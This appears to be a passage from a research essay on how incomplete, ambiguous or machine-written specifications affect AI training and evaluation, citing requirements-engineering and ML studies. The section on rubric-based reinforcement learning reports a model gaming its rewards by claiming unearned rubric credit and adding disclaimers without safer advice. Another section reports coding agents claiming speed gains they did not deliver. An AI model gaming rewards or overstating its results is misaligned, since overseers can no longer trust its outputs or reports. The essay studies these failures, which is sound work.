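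The most practical guarantee concerns testing a finished model. Draw n proxies from T, try the model on k new examples from each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. Losses must lie between 0 and 1. To be confident at level 1 − δ that at most a share ε of all proxies are violated by more than a margin γ, it is enough to take

n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε and k = ln 2 / (2γ²), both rounded up

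With δ and ε at 0.05 and γ at 0.1, this means 120 proxies with 35 examples each. To see why this is enough, suppose the model violates more than 5% of proxies by more than the margin. Each draw then has more than a 5% chance of selecting one of those proxies, and 35 examples reveal such a violation at least half the time. Each draw therefore detects a violation with a probability of at least 2.5%, so the chance that the model passes all 120 checks is below 5%.

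This guarantee holds regardless of how the model works or was trained, as long as the draws are independent and nobody uses the results to choose or improve the model. Anyone who uses them this way needs new draws for the next test.

A second guarantee covers a training method called proxy-boosting. The method first trains a model on an equally weighted mixture of the training proxies. It then tests that model on new examples, raises the weight of the proxies on which the model did worst, and trains another. After enough rounds, a system that picks one of these models at random for each use will, with high probability, satisfy every training proxy on average.

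The proof makes the strong assumptions that some single model can satisfy virtually every requirement by a margin, and that the training procedure comes close to the best possible model for every weighting it encounters. Even then, the guarantee covers only the proxies used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theory offers a way to test whether success on those proxies extends to new ones, but they leave open when it does.

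### When a model draws up the requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the proxies, but warn that it may share blind spots with the model being trained. They also say all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution T. They do not calculate how much harm a blind spot could do, but one can infer a bound from their definition.

Suppose that T matches what people want except that the agent never writes one class of requirement, such as legal duties, which makes up a share a of the total. A model could pass the test above and still violate every requirement in that class. The overall share of violations could then be as high as

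a + (1 − a)ε

If a is 10% and ε is 5%, this comes to 14.5%. Drawing more proxies from T reduces ε but does not affect a.

A class that the agent rarely writes is also poorly protected. If legal duties make up 1% of T, there is a 30% chance that 120 draws will include none of them. A model that violated all of them could also stay within the 5% allowance. The allowance counts violations regardless of their seriousness, so someone would have to deliberately give important requirements more weight in T.

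Asking the same agent for more requirements is unlikely to supply the missing intent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that rubrics from one model tend to be consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models. A second model might therefore reveal some requirements that the first omitted, though models that learned from similar text may omit some of the same ones.

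Requirements that people discover independently would make a better test. For the lender, these could come from auditors' findings, customer complaints and code reviews. The company could keep them out of training and use them only to evaluate the finished model. One auditor's report could add the missing log to T, even if the agent would never have written a test for it.

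## Does ambiguity in a task show itself?

The sales manager never mentioned an audit log, so a test for one has to come from somewhere else. She did mention duplicates, but her words can be read in more than one way. Ambiguity like this should be easier to catch than an omission, because several attempts at the task might produce different answers. Requirements researchers disagree about how much harm ambiguity does, and the harm depends largely on whether anyone notices it.

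### Kinds of ambiguity

Berry, Kamsties and Krieger (2003), in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, describe the kinds of ambiguity that turn up in contracts and software requirements. One-line tasks can illustrate the main ones:

| Kind | Where it comes from | Example task | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word has several meanings | "Keep the last record for each customer" | The most recent record, or the one lowest in the table |
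| Syntactic | The grammar allows several structures | "Delete customers who are inactive and owe nothing or have asked to leave" | Delete an active customer who has asked to leave, or keep her |
| Referential | A word such as "it" can point to several things | "Compare each record with its backup and delete it if they differ" | Delete the record, or the backup |
| Vagueness | There is no clear dividing line | "Flag customers who have not ordered recently" | A month, a year or anything between |
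| Domain-dependent | Only a reader who knows the setting can see the choice | "Stop the pumps if the water stays above 100 metres for over 4 seconds" | The average level, or the lowest level |

In the five-row customer table, both readings of "last" give the same result, because Ana Ruiz's newer record is also lower down. Either program would pass a test on those rows, so the test wouldn't reveal the ambiguity.

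Berry and colleagues call a requirement vague if it's unclear how to measure whether a system meets it. Non-functional requirements such as "fast response time" are often vague in this sense. They distinguish vagueness from generality, which is usually harmless. "Sue is visiting her cousin" leaves open whether the cousin is a man or a woman, but a listener can understand it without knowing. A task can likewise ask for a sorted list without naming a sorting method, as long as the test accepts any method.

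*Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) uses the pump rule, an example from software engineering, to show how domain knowledge matters. The rule could refer to the mean level over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square (a kind of average that gives high values more weight) or the minimum. The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing the other readings. That assumption is dangerous in a tank with waves. If the level swings between 99 and 107 metres every second, it averages about 103, but the pumps keep running because it never stays above 100 for four seconds.

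Domain-dependent ambiguities may also be the most common. One requirements document contained 54 ambiguities that depended on knowledge of the project or its setting and 4 that were purely linguistic. A proposer that checked only its pronouns and conjunctions would miss most of them.

### The danger of not noticing

A reader may take the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one, which Berry and colleagues call unconscious disambiguation. Such a reader has no reason to ask the writer which meaning is right. Berry and colleagues add that ambiguity causes more trouble when nobody can question the writer, as with a will. A solver in self-play similarly can't ask the proposer what a task means.

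Kamsties and colleagues argue that unnoticed ambiguity can cause disastrous failures, because the developers believe they have built what the customer wanted. Writing the requirement in a formal language doesn't solve the problem, because an engineer who misreads an ambiguous sentence will turn it into a formal statement that is "unambiguously wrong", and the customer often can't read the formal language well enough to object. The same can happen when a proposer turns an ambiguous request into a test, since the test contains only one reading of the request and doesn't show that there was another.

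In experiments at two German universities, even students who were looking for ambiguities missed most of them. Teams of three reviewers, who spent 4.5 hours in total, found 18% of the ambiguities with a general checklist and 25% with one designed for the type of system. Students who translated the document into a modelling language noticed only 9%. But these students interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly, so Kamsties and colleagues conclude that reviewers don't need to find them all.

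Some practitioners share the concern. For *Characterizing Requirements Smells*, Gentili and Falessi (2024) interviewed ten people at the defence company MBDA about twelve kinds of fault in requirements. Eight named ambiguity among the three most severe, and seven among the three most frequent. These are opinions from a single company. One interviewee said that evident ambiguity costs little because the team can resolve it before anybody writes code, but that ambiguity can be very expensive if nobody notices it until late testing or maintenance.

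### Tracing failures back to ambiguity

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a failed project. De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, studied a large data-processing system that had taken over 40,000 hours to build instead of the estimated 10,000. An independent test team found more than 100 blocking problems, and the project was cancelled. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements were an important cause.

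De Bruijn and Dekkers first measured ambiguity in a sample of 102 of the project's 279 requirements. Three professionals who didn't know the project wrote down what they thought each requirement meant, and they disagreed about 66 of them. Two reviewers with a checklist based on Berry and colleagues' handbook judged 82 to be ambiguous. Software that analyses Dutch grammar found more than one structure for 94, although many of those differences wouldn't confuse a human reader.

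They then looked for the causes of 40 of the most serious problems. They chose 35 at random and added the five that seemed most likely to involve ambiguity. They attributed a problem to ambiguity only if the software satisfied the requirement on one valid reading, the testers rejected it because of another, and a clearer text would have prevented the disagreement.

Only one problem met these conditions. A requirement said that batch processing should finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the testers found it too slow. The fix took about 550 hours, roughly 2% of the overrun. The contractor accepted that 27 of the other problems were errors in the software, and another five concerned something that no requirement covered. When de Bruijn and Dekkers looked more closely at 13 of the 27 supposed errors, they found that no requirement covered nine of them either. At least 14 of the 40 problems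 therefore involved something the document didn't ask for. Missing requirements also far outnumbered ambiguous ones in Ericsson's problem reports.

One failed project can't settle the question, but Berry and four other researchers later examined 40 industrial projects and reached a similar result. They found no correlation between the ambiguity of a project's requirements and its success, and ambiguity didn't lead to more defects during testing.

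De Bruijn and Dekkers suggest that the ambiguity did little harm because the contractor and the customer talked. The contractor knew from the start that the document was unclear and spent 180 hours on workshops with the customer. They suspect that a document with a better reputation could be riskier, because developers would question it less. Their case doesn't contradict Kamsties and colleagues, who worried about ambiguity that nobody notices.

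Rewriting an ambiguous requirement also takes time and can make it too restrictive. De Bruijn and Dekkers spent half a day rewriting five of the project's requirements, and the average length grew from 25 words to 46. Their reviewers then agreed on the meaning of four, but the new versions prescribed particular solutions and gave the developers less freedom than the customer had intended.

*Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 feature requests from two open-source projects, the messaging app Signal and the social network Mastodon, and judged 34 to be ambiguous, incomplete or both. Developers asked for no clarification on 39 of the 50, including at least 23 of those 34. Some of these may have caused no trouble, since developers often closed a request or pointed the user to an existing feature. The study didn't measure how often developers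 built the wrong thing.

### When the solver splits between two readings

A self-play loop usually has no conversation, so any warning that a task is ambiguous has to come from the solver's attempts. *R-Zero* is a useful case because it has no outside check. Its proposer gets the highest reward when half of the solver's ten answers agree, and no reward when all ten do.

Take the question "A shop cuts a price by 20% and then by another 10%. What is the total discount?" The answer is 28% if the second cut applies to the reduced price, and 30% if it applies to the original price. Different kinds of question can give the following results, leaving aside the penalty for repetition:

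| Question | The solver's ten answers | Share that agree | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | All the same | 1 | 0 |
| Clear but hard | Five correct, five different wrong answers | 0.5 | 1 |
| Easy but ambiguous | Five on each reading | 0.5 | 1 |
| Easy, with the same wrong reading every time | All the same | 1 | 0 |
| Hard, with the same wrong reading every time | Six the same, four different errors | 0.6 | 0.8 |

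If the solver's answers to the discount question split evenly between two readings, the question earns the highest possible reward, as if it were hard. An ambiguous question produces two groups of answers, while a hard one produces one group and scattered errors. But the reward uses only the size of the largest group, so it doesn't reflect this difference. Even the full pattern of answers wouldn't always distinguish the two cases, because a clear but hard question can also have one popular wrong answer.

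This rule can reward the proposer for writing ambiguous questions. An easy question earns nothing if it is clear, but it can earn the maximum if it has two readings that the solver is equally likely to choose. The solver's ten attempts won't always split evenly between the two readings, so the average reward is about 0.75. The question has an 89% chance of passing *R-Zero*'s filter, which keeps questions with three to seven matching answers. Whether proposers actually come to write more defective questions during training is an empirical question.

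The vote can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose the solver chooses the 28% reading six times out of ten on average, and the system breaks ties at random. Among the questions of this type that pass the filter, about 69% will have the 28% reading as their pseudo-label. Training on those labels would tend to strengthen the preference, which would make the next round of labels more one-sided. This is only a calculation from *R-Zero*'s rules, but a solver that starts out divided could end up always choosing the same reading, which would remove the disagreement that might have revealed the ambiguity.

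### When every attempt takes the same wrong reading

If the solver misreads an ambiguous question the same way every time, all ten answers can agree, and the question seems clear. *R-Zero* drops it as too easy, so the solver doesn't train on a wrong label, but nothing reveals the misreading. The greater risk is a hard question that the solver always misreads. The solver's calculation errors lower the agreement to, say, 60%, so the question passes the filter with a label based on the wrong reading.

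Ambiguity shows up differently when there is an independent check. In an induction task from *Absolute Zero*, a solver that always misreads the message may fail every attempt. The solve rate is then zero, so the proposer gets no reward and the task seems impossible.

The protection disappears when one model writes both the solution and the check from the same wrong reading of the task, as can happen in DeepSeek-V3.2's artificial environments. Berry and colleagues observe that two writers who break the same rules of grammar usually understand each other, and that confusion starts when only one of them knows the rules. By analogy, a proposer and a solver that share a base model may agree on what a task means even when the user meant something else.

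In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested how often models settle on one wrong reading. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and the open model Qwen3-32B on 378 problems from MBPP, 164 from HumanEval and 182 recent ones from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. For each problem, a model wrote up to ten programs. Richter and Papadakis ran them on the inputs from the benchmark's tests and grouped programs with identical outputs. They counted a case as "detrimental semantic collapse" if all ten programs were in one group and failed the benchmark's tests.

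This happened on over 10% of the MBPP problems, about 3% of those in HumanEval and up to 32% of those in LiveCodeBench. They then repeated the experiment with versions of the problems that other researchers had made unclear on purpose. The results for GPT-4.1-mini were:

| Problem descriptions | Single attempts that passed | Problems where all ten attempts agreed but failed |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, original | 75.8% | 11.1% |
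| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, with requirements missing | 32.7% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval, original | 84.1% | 3.0% |
| HumanEval, unclear | 71.4% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, original | 28.1% | 32.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, unclear | 25.2% | 31.9% |

Ambiguity showed itself on many problems. Across the benchmarks, programs written from the unclear versions disagreed almost three times as often on average as those written from the clear ones. But GPT-4.1-mini gave ten matching programs on 50.3% of the ambiguous MBPP problems. On 23.0% of the problems, all ten matched and were wrong, so when the programs fully agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. On HumanEval's unclear versions, programs that fully agreed were wrong only about 14% of the time. Those descriptions include example inputs and outputs, which partly make up for unclear wording.

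The 32% rate for LiveCodeBench shouldn't count as a measure of ambiguity. Making the descriptions less clear barely changed the rate, and Richter and Papadakis link its high level to the problems' difficulty. Their method counts every problem on which the programs agree and fail, whether the model misread the description or couldn't solve the problem.

In other cases, the benchmark may be at fault. One MBPP problem asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returned the largest number of either type, but the correct answer under the tests is the largest whole number. Many people would have read the request as Claude did. The failure shows that Claude's interpretation differed from the one used in the tests, but not which is better. On problems with missing or contradictory requirements, no solver could reliably work out the original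 intent. The important result for those problems is that ten attempts often gave no sign that anything was unclear.

More attempts would help, but they are expensive. If a solver chooses another reading with probability ε, the number of attempts k needed to see it at least once with probability 1 − δ is

k = ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

With 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), finding a reading that the solver chooses 1% of the time takes about 300 attempts. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the MBPP problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten attempts. By the same formula, ten matching answers rule out, with 95% confidence, only readings that the solver would choose at least 26% of the time.

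A training system would also have to write its own test inputs, but the main experiment used the benchmarks' inputs. When Claude wrote 1,000 inputs for each problem, agreement on a wrong answer became slightly more common in most of the unclear sets, apparently because the new inputs exposed fewer differences between wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, however, the rate fell by about half.

These results come from fairly short Python problems and models that are no longer the newest, but they are a reason to doubt any system that treats agreement between answers as a sign that a task is clear. For example, a method that asks a clarifying question only when answers differ would never ask one about these tasks.

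### The same task in other words

Repeating a request word for word may be a poor way to uncover what it leaves open. The experiment by Yang and colleagues on unstated requirements also varied which requirements each prompt stated, which let them compare how well a model met the same unstated requirement in different contexts. The share of outputs that met an unstated requirement varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. For 65% of the requirements, at least one combination of model and prompt met the requirement almost every time without being told to. But models were this reliable in fewer than half of all cases, so they must have failed under some prompts to meet many requirements that they met under others.

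Yang and colleagues studied omitted requirements rather than ways to detect ambiguity, but their results suggest that a model can behave consistently with one wording and change its behaviour with another. Comparing answers to several versions of a task might therefore reveal choices that don't show up in repeated attempts at one version.

People who inspect outputs also need to read many of them to discover an unstated requirement. Yang and colleagues calculate how many, using the formula above with ε as the chance that a single output reveals the requirement. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs and the model violates it half the time, ε is 10%, so a developer needs to read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation. If she notices only half of the violations she reads, she needs to read 59.

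Requirements engineers have an older test for ambiguity, which Berry and colleagues attribute to a researcher named Davis. Ten people each read a sentence and say what it means. Having one model attempt a task ten times is more like asking one person ten times. Using ten different models would be closer to Davis's test, though models trained on similar text may make the same assumptions.

Even Davis's test works only if at least one reader knows enough to see the other meaning. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger came across the pump rule while writing a handbook on ambiguity. Nobody had told them that there were waves in the tank, and all three read the rule the way the engineers had.

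## Are unlisted qualities lost?

A careful reader could question the words in an ambiguous request, but the sales manager's request has no words about speed or how easily another programmer could change the program next year. People who build software often leave such non-functional requirements unwritten too.

### Non-functional requirements in human projects

Ameller, Ayala and colleagues interviewed 13 software architects at 12 organisations in Spain, each about one project (*Non-Functional Requirements in Software Architecture Practice*, 2012). In ten of the projects, the architect was the only source of non-functional requirements, because the client never mentioned any or gave only broad hints. One client didn't ask for web pages to load within two seconds, but complained afterwards that they were slow.

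Nine of the architects had written down no non-functional requirements. Eleven said the finished project met all such requirements, but only eight described any check, and each of those eight had checked one to three kinds, such as speed or ease of use. One architect waited for the client to complain. Nobody mentioned checking security, although another architect said he would never think of a system as insecure.

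Four architects ignored some qualities because they expected the underlying technology to supply them. One gave no thought to document security because SharePoint, Microsoft's document management product, provided it. The lender's manager likewise relied on her old database for the audit trail, and this works only until somebody replaces the product.

Most of these organisations were small or medium-sized, and few of the projects were critical. The architect of an aerospace project had clear, verifiable requirements and checked reliability with statistical analysis and simulation. Non-functional requirements can therefore get careful treatment when the consequences of failure are serious enough.

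Other studies differ on how much people write down, but agree that they often handle non-functional requirements informally. Haindl and Plösch (2022), in *Tailoring Stakeholder Interests to Task-Oriented Functional Requirements*, interviewed experts at 11 companies in Austria. In 72% of the companies, people worked out these requirements in informal meetings, without a method or a checklist. The experts explained that "the engineers know what it should work like". Their companies defined security and maintainability fairly precisely, but performance and reliability vaguely or not at all. *How Do Software Architects Specify and Validate Quality Requirements?* reports that architects commonly specify non-functional requirements but rarely use automated tools to check them.

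Relying on what engineers know causes trouble when the engineers change. *Non-functional Requirements Documentation in Agile Software Development* (Behutiye, Karhapää et al., 2017) found that smaller agile companies prefer developers' tacit knowledge to documents, and that developers who join later struggle to understand the requirements. A solver starts every task like a new developer, without that tacit knowledge, and has no colleagues to ask.

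Unwritten requirements are also easier to drop. Interviews at five companies that make embedded systems, described by Robiolo and colleagues, suggested a link between not documenting a non-functional requirement and abandoning it during the project. Ameller and colleagues report that the interviewees said projects dropped 22.5% of these requirements on average.

Somebody who cares about a quality can still protect it. *How architects see non-functional requirements* (Poort, Martens and colleagues, 2012) surveyed architects and found that non-functional requirements did not harm a project's success as long as the architect knew how important they were. The exception was modifiability, the ease of changing software later, which tended to harm projects when the business depended heavily on it. But these studies cannot show how long a solver's habit of writing fast code would last under training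 that doesn't reward it.

### Why a test can miss them

Many requirements called "non-functional" can be tested, despite the name. In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) classified 530 requirements from 11 industrial specifications, all labelled either "non-functional" or with the name of a quality such as security. Of these, 75% described how the system should behave. For example, one required that nobody be able to change or delete an offer after submitting it, which is close to the lender's audit duty. About half of the 530 concerned behaviour visible from outside the system, so developers could have written system tests for them.

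Only 24 of the requirements (4.5%) concerned maintainability. One specification required the architecture and the programming to guarantee "an easy and efficient maintainability", which gives a tester nothing to measure. Eckhardt and colleagues could study only written requirements, and they excluded 16% of the original entries as out of scope or too vague to understand. We can therefore infer little from their figures about how testable the unwritten requirements would have been.

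Some qualities are hard to test because they depend on the whole system. The program that removes duplicates could be fast in its own test but lock the customer table while it runs, so that nobody in the office can open a record. Ease of maintenance becomes clear only when somebody next changes the code, which may be months later. Readability has no agreed unit, so experienced programmers can disagree about the same file. A test that compares the returned rows with the expected ones gives the same result whether or not the code has these qualities.

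### Training on rubrics that models wrote

The most direct experiment on unlisted qualities used written answers instead of code. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection that an automated system generated from reference answers. A judging model scored each answer against the rubric, and the weighted score was the reward.

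Such training can go wrong in two ways. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric omits something important. To separate these faults, Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They had a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluate the answers. The strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

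To measure the verifier's errors, they looked every 25 training steps at the criteria for which an answer had just begun to earn credit. They calculated the share of this new credit that all three panel models rejected:

| Field | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

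With the weak verifier, the solver increasingly learned to get credit it hadn't earned. For instance, it might give a recommendation without the required explanation or cover only one of two required points. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many.

A better verifier did not solve the other problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model that had trained with the strong verifier and compared its answers with those of the original, untrained model. When the panel judged by the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When it judged without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. These are the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

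| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This probably happened because the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, including 3.6 percentage points for correctness. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims rose along with the total number of claims.

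These weights can favor longer answers. Suppose an extra paragraph earns criteria worth 5% of the total but also contains the answer's first false statement. Even if the answer loses all 3.6% for correctness, its score still rises. A second false statement then doesn't lower the score further, because a criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" is either met or not.

The rubrics therefore gave correctness and brevity some weight, but not much. Brevity also competes directly with completeness, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem the loss comes from competition with a rewarded quality.

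The safety result shows that listing a quality isn't always enough to preserve it. Criteria for safety disclaimers carried 8.4% of the weight, and the trained model met 60.4% of them, up from 25.6%. The panel nevertheless rated its answers slightly less safe than before. The model had learned to add the warnings that the rubrics measured, without giving safer advice.

The panel's verdict calls for some caution because its members are models, and no doctors compared the two sets of answers. Even when the panel judged without the rubrics, it also had instructions that named the first five qualities in the table and told it to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. A reader who cares mostly about completeness might prefer the trained model. But the fall in factual correctness is hard to explain as a difference in taste, and each of the three models found it separately.

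Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the trained model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score on those rubrics rose from 0.21 to about 0.32, so the training had improved something that doctors value. When judged without rubrics, its answers were again more complete (up 0.84 points) but less correct (down 0.42) and much less concise (down 1.38). Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

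Physicians also gave most of the weight in their rubrics, 76.1%, to things an answer should contain. Both kinds of rubric therefore rewarded content more than the absence of faults, though the machine-written ones did so more strongly. Nobody trained a model on the physicians' rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have protected correctness and brevity better.

### Speed in changes made by agents

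Most of the evidence about code concerns what tests miss, rather than what models leave out when they write training tasks. The evidence about speed improvements is partly an exception, because coding agents often write tests for their own changes.

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 changes that six coding agents had proposed to public software projects to fix performance problems, such as slow code or heavy memory use. The agents changed tests in 37% of these fixes, but only 11% of the fixes included a test or benchmark of performance, even though improving performance was the purpose of every change.

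Qi and colleagues checked whether the fixes worked by rerunning 30 that changed a test and that the projects had accepted. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved performance by less than the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs that the tests did not cover. Most fixes did not change a test, so these proportions may not hold for them.

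Human developers do not seem to test performance much more carefully. In an earlier study that Qi and colleagues cite, only 15% of 570 performance fixes by people included any test changes. Another study found that about 20% of changes to the data-processing system Hadoop made some part of it significantly slower. A proposer trained to write tests on public code would have had few good performance tests to learn from.

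One of the agents, Cognition's Devin, sped up the code that finds free appointments in a calendar program from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. It also wrote such a test, with 2,000 date ranges and a limit of two seconds, which a maintainer tightened to one. The test would catch a return to the old speed, but a version that took 900 milliseconds, more than ten times as long as the new code, would still pass.

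### Code that the next person has to change

METR's maintainers reviewed changes written by models from 2024 and 2025, and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the share they would accept was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, after adjusting for their strictness. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mainly in code quality. Code can therefore become more acceptable in ways that the benchmark's tests do not measure, although METR's review cannot show what in the training caused this.

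A maintainer may reject a change for many reasons, so other researchers have tried to test the structure of the code separately. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a request for a change and two hidden sets of checks. One set tests what the program does, and the other whether the change keeps the code easy to extend. In one project, the agent has to make an addition function work for more and more types of number. Of 23 combinations of model and settings, 17 produced a separate copy of the function for each type. The copies add correctly, but every new type requires another one, whereas a single general definition would work for all of them.

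Of the 483 attempts, 64 passed every functional test but failed the structural checks. Another 36.2% passed both, so roughly a quarter of the programs that worked failed on structure. Letting models work as agents instead of answering directly raised the share that passed both from 28.2% to 45.0%, but barely helped with the hardest structural problems, such as unnecessary dependence between parts of a program.

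Zhu and colleagues designed the projects to make a poor shortcut tempting, so a quarter is too high an estimate for ordinary work. The structural checks can also be too strict. Some search for particular pieces of text in the code, but a programmer who will only ever need four types of number might reasonably write four short functions.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, avoided the need to define good structure. They measured how well an agent could build on existing code. Starting from 1,377 problems in four software benchmarks, they proceeded as follows:

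1. They removed the contents of the functions that the benchmark's solution would later change.
2. An agent rewrote those functions, and the researchers kept only versions that passed the tests of the original behaviour and had not already solved the benchmark problem.
3. An agent then tried to solve the benchmark problem twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's version.

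The agent did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46.3% of the problems when it started from human code and 38.6% from agent code. GLM 4.7, an open model, had the largest drop on that benchmark, at 13.1 points, while GPT-5 did very slightly better on agent code. Patel and colleagues ran each case only once, and some comparisons involved as few as 16 problems, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single difference.

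Both starting versions had passed the same tests, so the drop came from something those tests did not measure. Standard measures of maintainability, such as the number of separate paths through a function, mostly did not explain it. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained it best. Some of the loss may therefore have come from hidden differences in behaviour instead of untidy structure. The models in this experiment date from 2025 and early 2026.

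Evidence from software in use is more mixed. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code written by agents and by people in 182 public projects for about a year. Overall, developers later changed or removed lines from both groups at similar rates, but they corrected agents' code at a 46% higher rate. Agents' code also introduced more security weaknesses. The difference tended to be larger in projects that merged more changes without review.

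This study is valuable because it counts real repairs, but people and agents may have worked on different kinds of task. It also doesn't separate models by how they were trained. Like METR's review and the two experiments on code structure, it shows that passing tests is weak evidence of lasting quality, but not that model-written specifications made the problem worse. Only Mahmoud and colleagues trained a solver on machine-written specifications and observed what it lost.

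### Putting the qualities on the list

Someone who thinks automatic checks are enough could reply that the missing qualities can simply be added to the specification. Eckhardt and colleagues' results support this, since about half of the requirements they studied could have had system tests. The customer-records program supports it too. On 10,000 rows, comparing every pair takes about 50 million comparisons, or five seconds at the earlier rate of ten million a second, while a program with an index needs only about 10,000 look-ups. A test with that many rows and a one-second limit would distinguish the two and would add almost no work.

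Solvers can also act on a list when they see one. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubrics into the original model's instructions, the panel scored its answers 0.75 out of 1, up from 0.25 without them. Training never brought the model close to that level on questions without a rubric. Future users will not attach criteria to every question, so a solver also needs to answer well without seeing a list.

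In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed qualities in detail, turning five aspects of good Python code into 92 rules that a program can check. Among other things, the rules require explanatory comments, forbid outdated functions and limit how deeply conditions can be nested. The researchers then gave agents 188 tasks based on improvements that real projects had accepted, and scored each change by how many more rules the code satisfied afterwards.

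The best agent preserved the original code's behavior in only 70.0% of its valid attempts. Agents asked to improve one quality can therefore damage another, so the list has to include preserving existing behavior as well as making the improvement. Among the attempts that preserved the behavior, the agents' average improvement in the code's logic was between 0.0 and 1.3 points, compared with 1.5 for the developers' own changes.

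Xue and colleagues accepted only rules that a program could check by reading the code, without a person or a judging model. This makes the score repeatable but leaves out anything that requires judgment. For example, one rule checks whether most functions have a description, and a solver could satisfy it with uninformative descriptions. If such rules were used as rewards, a solver might learn to write uninformative descriptions, just as Mahmoud and colleagues' model learned to add disclaimers.

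Somebody also has to choose the limits. Haindl and Plösch propose a method in which the people concerned list what users do with a system and the qualities they care about, then agree on a limit for each pair of task and quality. Even four tasks and five qualities require 20 limits. In their example of an online bookshop, searching for a book must take less than 2 milliseconds, but writing a review may take up to 4. The part that changes credit card details must have a stricter modular structure than the search.

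Of the 11 experts who saw this method, five expected it to create extra work but thought the benefits would be worth it. Another two objected that they would have to write down standard expectations that normally need no documentation. A solver without human colleagues may need exactly those expectations in writing. A proposer could draft 20 limits in seconds, but it might lack the information to tell whether customers need an answer in 2 milliseconds or would be happy with 200.

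Checking smaller differences in speed takes a lot of computing time. Qi and colleagues cite research in which a 10% slowdown on rented cloud computers could be detected only when both versions ran on the same machine in random order. In ten Java and Go projects, a full set of performance tests took between 11 minutes and almost nine hours. At 11 minutes each, the eight attempts at a single training task would need about an hour and a half of computing.

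Maintainability is harder still, because the standard, easy-to-list measures did not explain most of the difference Patel and colleagues found. A training system could copy their method and reward a program according to how easily another solver extends it. Each reward would then require at least two pieces of work and depend on the choice of extension.

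## Can a model find out what people have not said?

Finding out that the sales manager needs a fast program and an audit trail is harder than writing tests for them. Human analysts interview the people concerned, watch them work or show them an early version of the system, and a model could do some of this too. But even experienced analysts miss a lot, partly because the people they ask can't say what they need.

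### Why people leave things out

Requirements researchers use the term "unknown known" for something a customer knows but an analyst doesn't learn. *Unknown knowns* (2011) lists four ways this happens. The customer may withhold the knowledge on purpose, fail to see that it matters, struggle to put it into words, or not realise she has it. A salesman at the lender, for instance, might not admit that he entered some customers twice to earn two commissions.

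Requirements can also be missing because the customer hasn't formed the wish yet, or because the analyst talked to the wrong person. These are some of the ways a requirement could go unmentioned at the lender:

| Why nobody mentions it | Example | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It seems obvious | Everyone in the office knows that the newest record counts | A question about records that disagree |
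| It is hard to put into words | An experienced clerk can tell when two records with different addresses belong to one person | Watching her work |
| The person doesn't know it yet | When the manager sees the cleaned table, she realises that she wanted to approve each deletion | An early version of the program |
| Nobody asked the right person | The auditor needs a record of deletions | An interview with the auditor |

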